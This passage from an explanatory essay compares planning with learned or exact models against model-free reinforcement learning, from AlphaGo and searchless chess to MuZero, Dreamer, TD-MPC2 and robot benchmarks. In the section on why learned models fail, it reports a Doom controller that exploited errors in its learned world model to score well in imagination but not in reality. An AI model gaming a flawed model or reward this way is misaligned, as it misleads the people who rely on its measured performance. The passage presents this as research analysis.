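so the simulation explores B. If it ends badly, with an evaluation of 0.10, B's average falls to (0.55 + 0.55 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.40. On the next simulation B scores 0.40 + 0.3 × √13 / 4 = 0.67, A scores 0.70, and the search goes back to A. After many visits the bonuses become small and the averages decide, so the search can end up rejecting the policy network's favourite move. AlphaGo itself used a constant of 5, which gives the prior more influence early on.

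When a simulation reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluated the position there with the value network and with a rollout, a very fast game played to the end by a cruder policy that matched human moves only 24.2% of the time. It averaged the two results and used that average to update Q for every move on the path. When its time ran out, it played the move with the most visits, because a few lucky simulations can inflate a move's average more easily than its visit count.

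### What each part was worth

To measure the contribution of each part, Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with some parts removed. They reported strength on the Elo scale, on which only differences between players matter. A player rated d points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game on average, so a lead of 200 points means about 76% of games and a lead of 400 about 91%. Each version had five seconds a move on the same machine.

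| Version of AlphaGo | Elo |
|---|---|
| Search with policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Search with policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Search with value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Search with value network | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with rollouts only | 1,457 |

(The versions without a policy network took their priors from a simpler policy based on local patterns.)

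The full system rated 1,373 points above its policy network playing alone. But the version that searched without either network had the lowest rating, and the policy network won 78% of its games against it without simulating any moves. AlphaGo's gain from planning therefore depended heavily on the quality of the learned judgements that guided the search.

The policy network in the table is the one trained on human moves. The version refined by reinforcement learning was not in the tournament, but it scored 80% against the human-trained network. That corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, which would put it near 1,760, still more than 1,100 points below the full system.

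AlphaGo played better when its search used priors from the weaker, human-trained policy network instead of the stronger network refined by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. This concentration is harmless in a reactive policy if the top-ranked move is usually right. But a search must explore alternatives to reveal when that move is wrong, and it rarely explores moves with very low priors. AlphaGo did, however, play better with a value network trained on the refined policy's games.

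The policy network that averaged over eight board orientations was also stronger without search but weaker with it, because it was slower. It won 69% of its games against AlphaGo's usual network when neither used search. Inside the search it won 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of about 5, leaving time for far fewer evaluations. A developer would therefore choose a different network for a planner than for a reactive player.

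### AlphaGo Zero and its own search as teacher

AlphaGo used search only to choose its moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which also used search to train its network. Training started from random weights and used no human games. A single network took the board and its recent history as input and produced move probabilities p and a value v. The search no longer used rollouts and evaluated positions with the network alone, but it still used the exact rules of Go.

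In self-play, the program ran 1,600 simulations at each position and turned the visit counts into a second set of move probabilities, π. These usually picked out much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities did, because they took the results of looking ahead into account. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner z, the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's, and the last discourages large weights θ.

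Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search visits them 400, 1,120 and 80 times. With π proportional to visits, the targets are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The second term is 1.09 and would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly. Training therefore moves probability from the first move to the second. The next search starts with better priors and reaches good moves sooner, which produces better targets.

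Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator", meaning a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. Training a network to reproduce the output of a slower procedure is called distillation. AlphaGo Zero alternated the two steps, distilling each improved policy back into the network before searching again. The network received a separate target for every position, computed by trying out moves in a model of the game, whereas policy gradient gives all of a player's moves in a game the same signal, the result. This training was model-based, even though the network it produced can play without a model.

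After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games and entered it in a tournament both with and without search. The full system reached a rating of 5,185, while the network alone, always playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. The network's rating was above Fan Hui's 2,908 and only 89 points below that of the distributed version of AlphaGo that had beaten him, which ran on 176 graphics processors.

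The gap between the network and the full system is 2,130 points, which gives the network an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(2130/400)) ≈ 1 / 211,000

or about one win in 211,000 games. (The formula printed in the paper has e in place of 10, which would make it one in about 200. But the same paper equates a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning, and only base 10 fits that.)

Nobody could confirm odds like these by playing the games. The estimate depends on a chain of results between programs of intermediate strength, and every 400 points of error in the rating gap changes the odds tenfold. Silver and colleagues warn that AlphaGo's ratings are unrealistically high when based only on games between its own versions, so they added its results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

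The scale can work well for moderate gaps. AlphaGo Zero rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. The formula predicts a score of 87%, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games in a separate match. But in the tournament of AlphaGo versions, the scale failed badly at a gap of only 560 points. It predicted that the policy network alone would win about 4% of its games against the search with a value network and rollouts, and the policy network won 48%. A single rating cannot capture how some players do unusually well against particular opponents. It is safe to conclude that the search made AlphaGo Zero far stronger, but the figure of one in 211,000 is not a measurement.

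The network's impressive strength without search is weak evidence of what model-free training can achieve, because a planner supplied its training targets for 40 days. It does show that one network can hold much of what a search works out, enough to compete with the first AlphaGo. AlphaGo's refined policy network is better evidence on model-free training, though even that started from human moves and trained for a single day. Neither paper reports how strong the larger network would have become with policy gradient alone and the same amount of computation, so the two training methods cannot be compared fairly.

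### Chess without search

AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, and volunteers rebuilt it as an open-source engine called Leela Chess Zero. Leela's main rival is Stockfish, which searches far more positions with a much smaller network. According to DeepMind (2018), AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. If better evaluation of positions can make up for searching a thousandth as many, perhaps it could replace search entirely.

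Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested this with Stockfish 16 as the teacher. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion examples, which would take one machine about 24 years of continuous computation. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from a position and a move. The largest had 270 million parameters.

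The network predicts a value for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest value. Sutton and Barto described this shortcut for action values. The network cannot have memorised the answers, since almost every game of chess soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. It found the complete solution to 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% of which began from a position in the training data.

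Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela, with and without search. Some of the programs used only the policy network, in a single pass. Others used a value network to compare the positions that legal moves would lead to, which strictly speaking is one step of lookahead using the rules.

| Program | Policy network only | Values of all legal moves compared | With search |
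|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | – | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, its teacher | – | – | 2,711 |

The largest network was rated 412 points below its teacher, which implies a score of about 9% against the teacher. Removing a search of only 400 simulations lowered the ratings of AlphaZero and Leela by more than 400 points each, even when they could still compare values one move ahead.

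The same network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It reached only 2,299 against other programs on the site. The researchers suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost games that a program would play on, because the two groups rarely play each other, which makes their ratings hard to compare, and because programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

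Some of the network's weaknesses come directly from its lack of planning. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could keep switching between ways of winning without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by using Stockfish, a search engine, so the program relied on search to finish some won games even though it was meant to play without it. If the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. The network also received only the current position as input, so it could not detect when a repeated position was about to produce a draw. The program checked separately for an immediate repetition, but it could not plan to avoid one that was several moves away.

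*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes the Chessformer, a network with an attention mechanism suited to the way chess pieces move. Monroe and Chalmers trained it on 500 million stored self-play games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 positions before each move. Using its policy alone, the Chessformer played better than the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. It rated 2,347 on a scale that fixed the Ruoss network at 2,299. Comparing the values of all legal moves raised its rating by only 38 points, to 2,385.

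Monroe and Chalmers also give an example in which the network evaluated a position better than a deep search did. In a game against Stockfish, Leela reached a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. The Chessformer gave 92.8% probability to the only move that held the draw. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated the game as won for its own side, and for more than 100 moves its evaluation stayed at a level that normally means a near-certain win. Search works badly when the important fact is that nothing will change however far ahead one looks. The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

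### Searchless chess in 2026

The most successful chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a study of language models and chess (2026), quotes a computer chess rating list of 19 April 2026 with Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444. These ratings are on a different scale from those above. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) put a better version of their network into Leela's search. This added more than 100 Elo points, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. Developers who want the strongest player evidently use a better network to improve the planner rather than remove it.

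*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a smaller project in which a network's policy alone had a rating of 1,658, and the same network with 100,000 searches a move had a rating of 3,251. The last tenfold increase in search added 137 points, far less than the earlier increases did.

A good network without search can still beat a planner with a weaker network, as AlphaGo's policy network beat Pachi. *CHSM8* (2026) introduces a chess transformer, two versions of which choose each move in a single pass, without search. In direct games, these versions came out about 50 to 70 rating points ahead of ChessLFM, another recent chess network, even though ChessLFM was using a search that had raised its own rating by about 310 points. Against Stockfish, however, they rated about 100 points below ChessLFM.

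Ratings throughout the field depend this much on the choice of opponents. Against Stockfish, *CHSM8* rates the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues at 2,505 and their medium-sized network at 2,584, the reverse of the original order. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" to "grandmaster" for such players. They point out that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, in which people have hours to think. Apart from online blitz, the only games against a person that they found were a five-game exhibition. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes this exhibition, in which Leela's policy network won every game against a strong club player rated a little over 2,100, well below grandmaster level.

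Miłosz and colleagues also observe that every strong searchless chess network learned by imitating a stronger, slower teacher. They see two problems with imitating a search. The move that a search visits most isn't always the best one for a player who can't search later in the game. A player without search also makes different mistakes from the planner, so it reaches positions that seldom appear in the planner's games.

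They therefore started from Leela's released Chessformer and trained it further by self-play, with no tree search either in training or in play. Their policy-gradient update credits each move with the change in the player's estimated chance of winning:

advantage = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

The opponent moves next, so v(s′) is the opponent's chance of winning and the player's is 1 − v(s′). If the player's chance is 0.55 before a move and the opponent's is 0.40 after it, the move earns 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05. The calculation uses only the move actually played, so this stage is model-free. An additional penalty kept training from eliminating moves that the original network rated highly.

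After about 2,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on a set of 100,000 puzzles and from 77% to 81% on positions with a forced mate in four. Playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains but lost about 260 Elo points, so solving more puzzles did not by itself make a better player.

The improvements came from moves that the original network had ranked second or third. Where it had given the solution a probability below about 5%, further training never recovered it. The network's skill still came overwhelmingly from Leela's search, and model-free training only reordered moves that the network had already learned from that search to treat as promising. The run of 2,000 steps was too short to show how much more such training could improve the network. Because the run started from a distilled network, it also doesn't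 show how strong a searchless player could become without ever learning from a planner.

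## Learned world models against model-free training on benchmarks, 2018 to 2026

AlphaGo and the chess engines could search far ahead because the rules of their games specify exactly what each move does. A robot, or a program that sees only the screen of a video game, has no such rules and must learn its model from experience, so the model will be wrong in places. Researchers have mostly tested whether such a model is still worth having on two kinds of benchmark: games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, and simulated robots that have to walk, run or handle objects.

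These comparisons can measure how much experience an agent needs, what score it eventually reaches, or how much computation it uses. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. Most benchmarks fix the amount of experience and report the score at that point, so they measure how fast an agent learns rather than the score it could eventually reach.

### Planning with a learned model

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, describe how MuZero replaces the rulebook in AlphaZero's search with three networks:

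s₀ = h(recent observations)

r₁, s₁ = g(s₀, a₁)

p, v = f(s₁)

MuZero's network h turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The network g takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The network f gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state. MuZero builds a search tree much as AlphaGo Zero does, except that it uses g instead of the game's rules to move from one position to the next.

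To train the networks, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds the actions taken through g for five steps. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted values with the returns that followed, and the predicted move probabilities with the search's visit counts. Training doesn't require the hidden states to resemble a board or a screen, so the model can leave out any detail that never affects the reward.

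MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. On Atari, researchers usually report a human-normalised score, which is 0% for random play and 100% for a human tester. MuZero's median score over 57 games was 2,041% after 20 billion frames, while R2D2, a model-free agent, reached 1,921% after 37.5 billion. MuZero, the planner, scored slightly higher with about half the experience, though both agents played for far longer than any person could.

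*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu et al., 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which adapts MuZero to learn from about two hours of play. With so little data, rewards alone are too rare to train a good model, so EfficientZero also trains g to predict the hidden state that h computes from the real next screen. It predicts the total reward over several steps, which is easier than predicting the exact moment of each reward. It also uses its current model to recompute the value targets for old data.

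A robot's joints can turn by any amount, so a planner cannot try every action in turn. TD-MPC2, by Hansen, Su and Wang (2024), samples several hundred short sequences of actions, some of them from a learned policy. It predicts the total reward for each, keeps the best, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this a few times. It then carries out only the first action of the plan and starts again at the next step. Its plans are usually three steps long, and a learned value function estimates everything after that. If the predicted rewards are 1, 0 and 2, the value at the end is 10 and γ is 0.9, the plan is worth

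1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 10 = 9.91

The value function contributes 7.29 of this total. A planner with such a short horizon therefore chooses mostly by comparing the value function's stored estimates, as AlphaGo's search did with its networks.

### Training a policy on imagined experience

An agent can also use its model only for training, as Dyna did, and act from a policy without looking ahead. The best-known early example with neural networks is *World Models* (2018) by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. In their agent, one network compressed each screen into a short list of numbers, and a recurrent network predicted the next list from the current one and the action. A very small controller chose actions from the compressed screen and the recurrent network's memory.

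Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller for a car-racing game in the real game, without using the learned model to simulate any training experience. Access to the recurrent network's memory still raised the average score from 632 to 906. For a second game, based on *Doom*, in which the player had to dodge fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the learned model. They then moved it to the real game, where it survived long enough to count as solving the task.

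The Dreamer agents develop this design. DreamerV3 repeats three steps. First, it plays and stores what happens. Second, it trains a world model on the stored sequences to reconstruct each observation and to predict rewards, the end of an episode and the next hidden state. Third, it starts from hidden states in the stored data, simulates about 15 steps ahead with its current policy, and trains the policy and a value function on the results. When it acts in the real environment, it samples actions from the policy without simulating future steps.

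*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which outperformed specialised agents across more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human demonstrations or a hand-made series of easier tasks. Getting a diamond requires gathering materials and crafting tools in a long sequence, with hardly any reward on the way. A successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned to collect diamonds using only recorded play and practice inside its model, but it found them in fewer than 1% of its test episodes.

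### An agent that learns how to plan

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) lets the agent learn its own search procedure, whereas MuZero's was written by hand. By default, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps before each real one. At each imaginary step, it chooses an action to try in the learned model and decides whether to go back to the present state and start a new sequence of actions. It receives the predicted result and a summary that includes the average and best returns found so far and how often it has tried each action.

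Only real steps earn rewards, and an ordinary model-free algorithm uses those rewards to train both real and imaginary actions. The agent therefore learns to simulate in whatever way improves its real actions. It could learn tree search, or learn to ignore the model. In Sokoban, it learned to abandon an imagined sequence of moves once a box was permanently stuck, whereas MCTS returns to the start whenever it reaches the edge of its tree.

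Thinker solved about 95% of Sokoban levels after 50 million frames, whereas the same learning algorithm without the model solved 57%. The model-free DRC solved 93%, far more than MuZero. On 57 Atari games with 200 million frames, adding the model raised the median score from 102% to 261%. Rainbow, a strong model-free agent from 2017, scores 223% on the same measure, so much of the gain came from starting with a weak baseline. Chung and colleagues saw no advantage in games where single actions have little effect. In *Q\*bert*, for example, the player makes a real decision only once every five or more actions, and Thinker looked at most five steps ahead.

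### Why learned models fail

Small errors add up when a planner feeds each prediction into the next. Suppose each predicted step is right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and no later step repairs an earlier one. A five-step prediction is then wholly right with probability

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

and a 50-step prediction with probability

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Real errors are rarely this regular. Some wrong predictions don't matter, while others put the model in a situation unlike any in its training data, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. But the calculation shows why TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead, Thinker five, and DreamerV3 about 15. Each uses a learned value function to estimate the return beyond those steps.

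Planning also makes a model's errors more harmful than they would be if plans were chosen at random. If 100 plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimates of them have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. The planner will choose that plan because the model overestimates it the most. The more plans the planner considers, the larger this overestimate will be on average.

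Ha and Schmidhuber saw an extreme case in their *Doom* game, where the controller learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from ever firing. With the model's randomness set close to its minimum, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the imagined game but 193 in the real one, no better than random play at 210. Making the model more random stopped this strategy from working because the model's errors became harder to exploit. At the best setting, the controller lasted 918 steps in the imagined game and 1,092 in the real one.

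Even a correct model can spoil learning if the agent practises from the wrong mixture of states. van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, illustrate this with two states whose estimated values are w and 2w. All rewards are zero, so the right answer is w = 0. With γ at 0.99, an imagined step from the first state to the second gives a target of

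0.99 × 2w = 1.98w

This target is above the first state's current value, w, so the update increases w, which also increases the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update and, starting from 1, passes 100 within 50 updates. In ordinary experience, the agent would also update the second state, which pulls w back down. The runaway growth happens when the agent practises from the first state much more often than the model's transitions lead to it.

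For simple linear value estimates, van Hasselt and colleagues prove that replaying complete recorded episodes uniformly cannot go wrong in this way, because the record contains both the states the agent visited and those that followed. Replacing the recorded next states with a model's predictions removes that guarantee. They argue that using models to choose actions is safer. If a model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, a planner will try it and discover the mistake, while an agent that practises only in the model may keep relying on it. *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same title as Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, calls such inaccuracy "model bias" and describes it as the characteristic weakness of model-based methods. Model-free agents avoid it because they don't depend on multi-step predictions.

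### Two hours of Atari

Models let an agent learn more from the same data, so their advantage should be clearest where data is scarce. The Atari 100k benchmark allows about 100,000 actions, or two hours of play, in each of 26 games. In 2019 Kaiser and colleagues reported good results on it for SimPLe, which learned to predict the screen and trained its policy only on simulated play. They compared SimPLe with other agents, including Rainbow.

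But Rainbow's developers had chosen its settings for 50 million actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues adjusted them for 100,000. Their version replayed 32 stored transitions after every action instead of every fourth, used rewards over 20 steps instead of 3, and started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. It matched SimPLe's final score after 70,000 actions. By 100,000, its score was about 25% higher, and it did better in 17 of the 26 games. It used 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million imagined ones, each of which took longer to produce than a replayed one.

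SimPLe's advantage over Rainbow came largely from Rainbow's poor settings. Both agents are now outdated, but the result shows why early claims for models need care. Van Hasselt and colleagues had predicted it, reasoning that a model that only predicts single steps from states the agent has already visited can at best reproduce what the replay buffer already holds.

EfficientZero restored the lead to planners in 2021. Then *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) introduced a model-free agent, BBF, that learned about as well from the same two hours. The paper gives the raw scores for random play, a human tester and both agents, from which the human-normalised scores follow. For six of the games they are:

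| Game | EfficientZero | BBF |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 8% | 14% |
| Amidar | 8% | 14% |
| Assault | 200% | 361% |
| Asterix | 306% | 45% |
| Bank Heist | 46% | 97% |
| Boxing | 438% | 714% |

BBF scores higher than EfficientZero in five of the six games, but it beats the human tester in only two, compared with EfficientZero's three, because it falls just short in Bank Heist. Over all 26 games, EfficientZero beats the human tester in 14 and BBF in 12. Counting games above a threshold is therefore a poor way to rank the two. EfficientZero's scores are also much less certain, because they are averages of only three training runs per game, compared with 50 for BBF. The safest conclusion is that neither has a clear lead.

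BBF borrows an idea from model-based agents. During training, its network also has to predict its own future hidden states, although BBF chooses actions by their stored values and never simulates. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) says this task gives the agent richer internal representations early in training. The task was probably not the main reason for BBF's success, since *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) ranks it sixth in importance among BBF's ingredients. A larger network comes first, followed by more updates for each observation and periodic resets of some of the weights.

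### Simulated robots in 2025

Two model-free agents from 2025 challenge DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 more directly. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) suspect that a model is useful mainly for the representation an agent acquires by learning it. Their agent, MR.Q, learns to compress a state and an action into a list of numbers from which it can predict the reward, the next compressed state and whether the episode will end. It trains these predictions over five steps. MR.Q never plans. Its value function and policy take the compressed state as input and learn only from real transitions.

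A theoretical result supports this idea. Suppose an agent's value estimates are weighted sums of fixed features. The agent can learn the weights with model-free updates, or it can fit linear models of the reward and the next features and compute the values from them. Fujimoto and colleagues, following earlier work, prove that both methods arrive at the same weights. In this setting, a model therefore adds nothing once the features are chosen, and the quality of the features is what matters. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, whose features change during training.

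Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q in 118 environments with one set of settings. MR.Q had the highest average on the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, whether it received joint positions or only images. DreamerV3 did not learn the suite's dog or humanoid tasks at all in the time allowed. It did better than MR.Q at Atari, but with 40 times as many parameters. MR.Q came slightly behind TD7, another model-free agent, on a separate set of walking and running tasks.

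Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went further and left out prediction altogether. Their agent, SimbaV2, uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm from 2018, with a redesigned network. The main change keeps the network's weights and internal signals at a fixed length, which stops them from growing as training goes on. The agent also learns a distribution over returns instead of a single average. They compared it with other agents on 57 robot tasks, each after one million steps:

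| Agent | Use of a model | All 57 tasks | 21 easier control tasks | 7 dog and humanoid tasks | 14 HumanoidBench tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | none | 0.554 | 0.762 | 0.136 | 0.279 |
| DreamerV3 | imagined practice | 0.397 | 0.714 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| TD-MPC2 | planning at each step | 0.749 | 0.889 | 0.465 | 0.710 |
| SimbaV2 | none | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.729 | 0.776 |

(Scores are normalised, and 1 is roughly the maximum or a reference level. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated human-like robot.)

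TD-MPC2 clearly outperforms plain SAC. It is also slightly ahead of SimbaV2 on the easier tasks, but by less than the margin of error. A better network raised SAC's overall score by 0.338, which is more than the 0.195 gap between SAC and TD-MPC2. Anyone who had compared only those two agents would have credited planning with an advantage that a better network could more than supply. TD-MPC2 might also improve with the same network, and Lee and colleagues suggest trying this. Without that test, the table compares whole agents and cannot isolate the effect of planning.

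The table is also consistent with DreamerV3's results in *Nature*, because it covers only tasks in which the agent receives a short list of measurements, such as joint angles, and gets frequent rewards. Learning to walk in this setting requires precise, quick reactions, whereas collecting a diamond in *Minecraft* requires a long series of different steps, with camera images as input and rare rewards. A reactive policy has the advantage on benchmarks that resemble the walking task.

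Even these researchers disagree about which agents are "model-free". The MR.Q paper uses the term in its title, but Lee and colleagues list MR.Q as a model-based agent, presumably because of its predictions. Under the definitions used here, MR.Q has a world model but doesn't consult it when acting or use it to generate experience.

Model-free agents generally need less computation. MR.Q trains and runs much faster than DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. With only one update per real step, SimbaV2 still scores 0.848, well above TD-MPC2. Thinker takes 20 steps for every real one and must also train its model. The extra computation matters less when real experience is hard to collect, for example on a physical robot that can break. Models have an advantage there that doesn't show up in a simulator that can run a million steps overnight.

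### Taking the planning away

Comparing different agents cannot settle what planning adds, because they differ in many other ways. Removing planning from one agent and leaving the rest unchanged is more informative. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2021) did this with MuZero on tasks including simulated robots, Atari games, Sokoban and Go on a small board.

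MuZero uses search to provide better targets for its policy, to choose the actions that produce its training data, and to choose actions in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues found that search helped mainly during training, through both the targets and the data. Simple, shallow planning worked as well as deep tree search in most tasks, but not in those that required the most difficult reasoning. Planning alone was not enough to make an agent cope well with situations it had not trained on.

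On most of these tasks, the policy learned from search during training, as AlphaGo Zero's network did, and could eventually act well without it. This supports using planning to train agents, but it counts against the idea that a good agent must plan each time it acts.

Thinker reports a different result for Sokoban. Chung and colleagues varied the number of imaginary steps allowed to a fully trained agent, and tested a policy that had learned to imitate the agent's real actions. Planning before each move still improved results significantly at the end of training. Nine imaginary steps for each real one gave the full benefit, whereas earlier researchers had needed about 2,000 MCTS simulations to do well at the game. A new level can require a combination of pushes that the policy has never met, which leaves more mistakes for planning to correct.

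MR.Q allows the reverse experiment, removing prediction from an agent that doesn't plan. Without predictive training, its average score on the control tasks, where the maximum is 1, fell by 0.19 when it observed joint positions but by only 0.07 when it observed images. On Atari, its average human-normalised score fell by 78 percentage points. Predicting five steps ahead instead of one made almost no difference on robot tasks but raised the Atari score by about 33 percentage points. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the representation may be the most valuable part of model-based learning, even in agents that plan. They acknowledge that harder problems such as Go may be needed to show a reliable benefit from search.

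Hafner and colleagues' experiments with DreamerV3 support the same conclusion. Its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it observed, and less on the rewards and values that train MuZero's model. Learning to predict the world can thus improve an agent that never uses the predictions to choose an action.

### How large the gap could be in theory

On the benchmarks, the two kinds of agent differ modestly in how much experience they need, but on some problems the difference can be exponential. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a family of tasks that each last H steps. A model-based algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any of them in a number of attempts that grows as a polynomial in H. On some of them, any model-free algorithm, in the paper's sense of the term, needs a number that grows at least as fast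 as 2ᴴ, which is about a million when H is 20.

For example, someone opening a lock with 20 two-way switches has to try about 524,000 combinations on average if they learn only whether the door opened. If they can also watch how each switch moves the mechanism, they can work out the switches separately.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- the model-based algorithm starts with a list of at most 2ᴴ candidate models, one of which is exactly right;
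- the model-free algorithm perceives a situation only through the values and actions that its candidate value functions and policies assign to it;
- computation is free, and only experience counts.

The theorem depends mostly on its second assumption, that a model-free algorithm discards everything about an observation except what the candidates recommend or how much reward they predict. BBF and MR.Q don't have this restriction, since they take the raw screen as input and learn to predict what comes next. The theorem shows that values can carry much less information than a model, but it doesn't limit most of the agents that researchers call model-free. A real model-based agent also usually wouldn't have the right model on its list. For a much simpler class of problems, with linear environments and quadratic costs, Tu and Recht (2019) found a gap that grows with the number of state dimensions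 rather than exponentially with time.

### New tasks and data without rewards

As in the two-room example, a change in rewards makes stored values wrong but doesn't affect a model of what each action leads to. So models should help most when an agent learns about an environment before it finds out its task there.

*Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023) tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and making tools. Agents first explored for 150 million steps with a reward for novelty in place of the game's own rewards. A fixed, random network turned every screen into a list of numbers, and the agent learned to predict that list. The agent's prediction error was its reward, because errors are large for unfamiliar screens and shrink with repetition. Each agent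 then had a million steps to learn the real task.

The model-based agent was a version of MuZero, and the model-free agent was a Q-learner with the same basic network. Walker and colleagues transferred what one agent had learned to the other to separate the effect of exploring with a model from the effect of learning the task with a model.

| Exploration, then task learning | Score | Final reward |
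|---|---|---|
| Model-based, then model-based | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| Model-based, then model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free, then model-based | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Model-free, then model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| No exploration, then model-based | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The score favours breadth over repetition. With sᵢ as the percentage of episodes in which the agent managed achievement i, it is

S = exp( average of ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

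An agent with a 50% success rate on each of two achievements scores 50, while one with 100% on the first and 0% on the second scores only 9, so an agent can collect a fair amount of reward and still have a low score.

Only the agent that used a model in both phases did well. When Walker and colleagues erased its dynamics model before the second phase, its performance fell, and erasing the policy it had learned while exploring reduced it further. Both the model and the policy therefore helped on the new task, which agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' finding that planning alone doesn't generalise well.

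The benefit may be smaller than it looks in the table. DreamerV3 scored 14.5 after the same million steps of the task with no exploration phase, so exploring for 150 million steps brought MuZero only slightly above another model-based agent that hadn't explored first. The experiment is better evidence for using models on new tasks than for learning them in advance.

The advantage also shrank as the environments became less alike. On RoboDesk, a simulated arm at a desk whose objects stayed the same, the agent that had explored with a model learned faster than one trained from scratch but ended up no better. On Meta-World, where the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects and arrangements, exploring with a model gave a small lead over starting from scratch for about the first 20 million frames and none afterwards. Model-free exploration was worse than no exploration. Walker and colleagues suspect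 that only knowledge of the arm itself carried over. A model helps much less when actions have unfamiliar effects than when only the goal is new.

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, studies agents that learn only from recordings of states and actions, without rewards, and must later carry out navigation tasks. The model-based agent learns to compress each state and predict how an action changes the compressed state, then uses these predictions to plan. The paper compares it with other methods, including goal-conditioned policies, which take a goal as an input and choose actions to achieve it.

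Neither approach was best throughout. Model-free agents gained most from large amounts of high-quality data. The planner needed less data, coped better with poor recordings and adapted better to new layouts. It was about as good as the leading model-free methods at stitching, which means joining parts of separate recorded trips into a route that no single recording contains. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* therefore makes a stronger case for planning than the standard benchmarks do, but only for navigation in environments without chance events. Compounding errors are easiest to control in such environments, and chance events would test the planner more severely.

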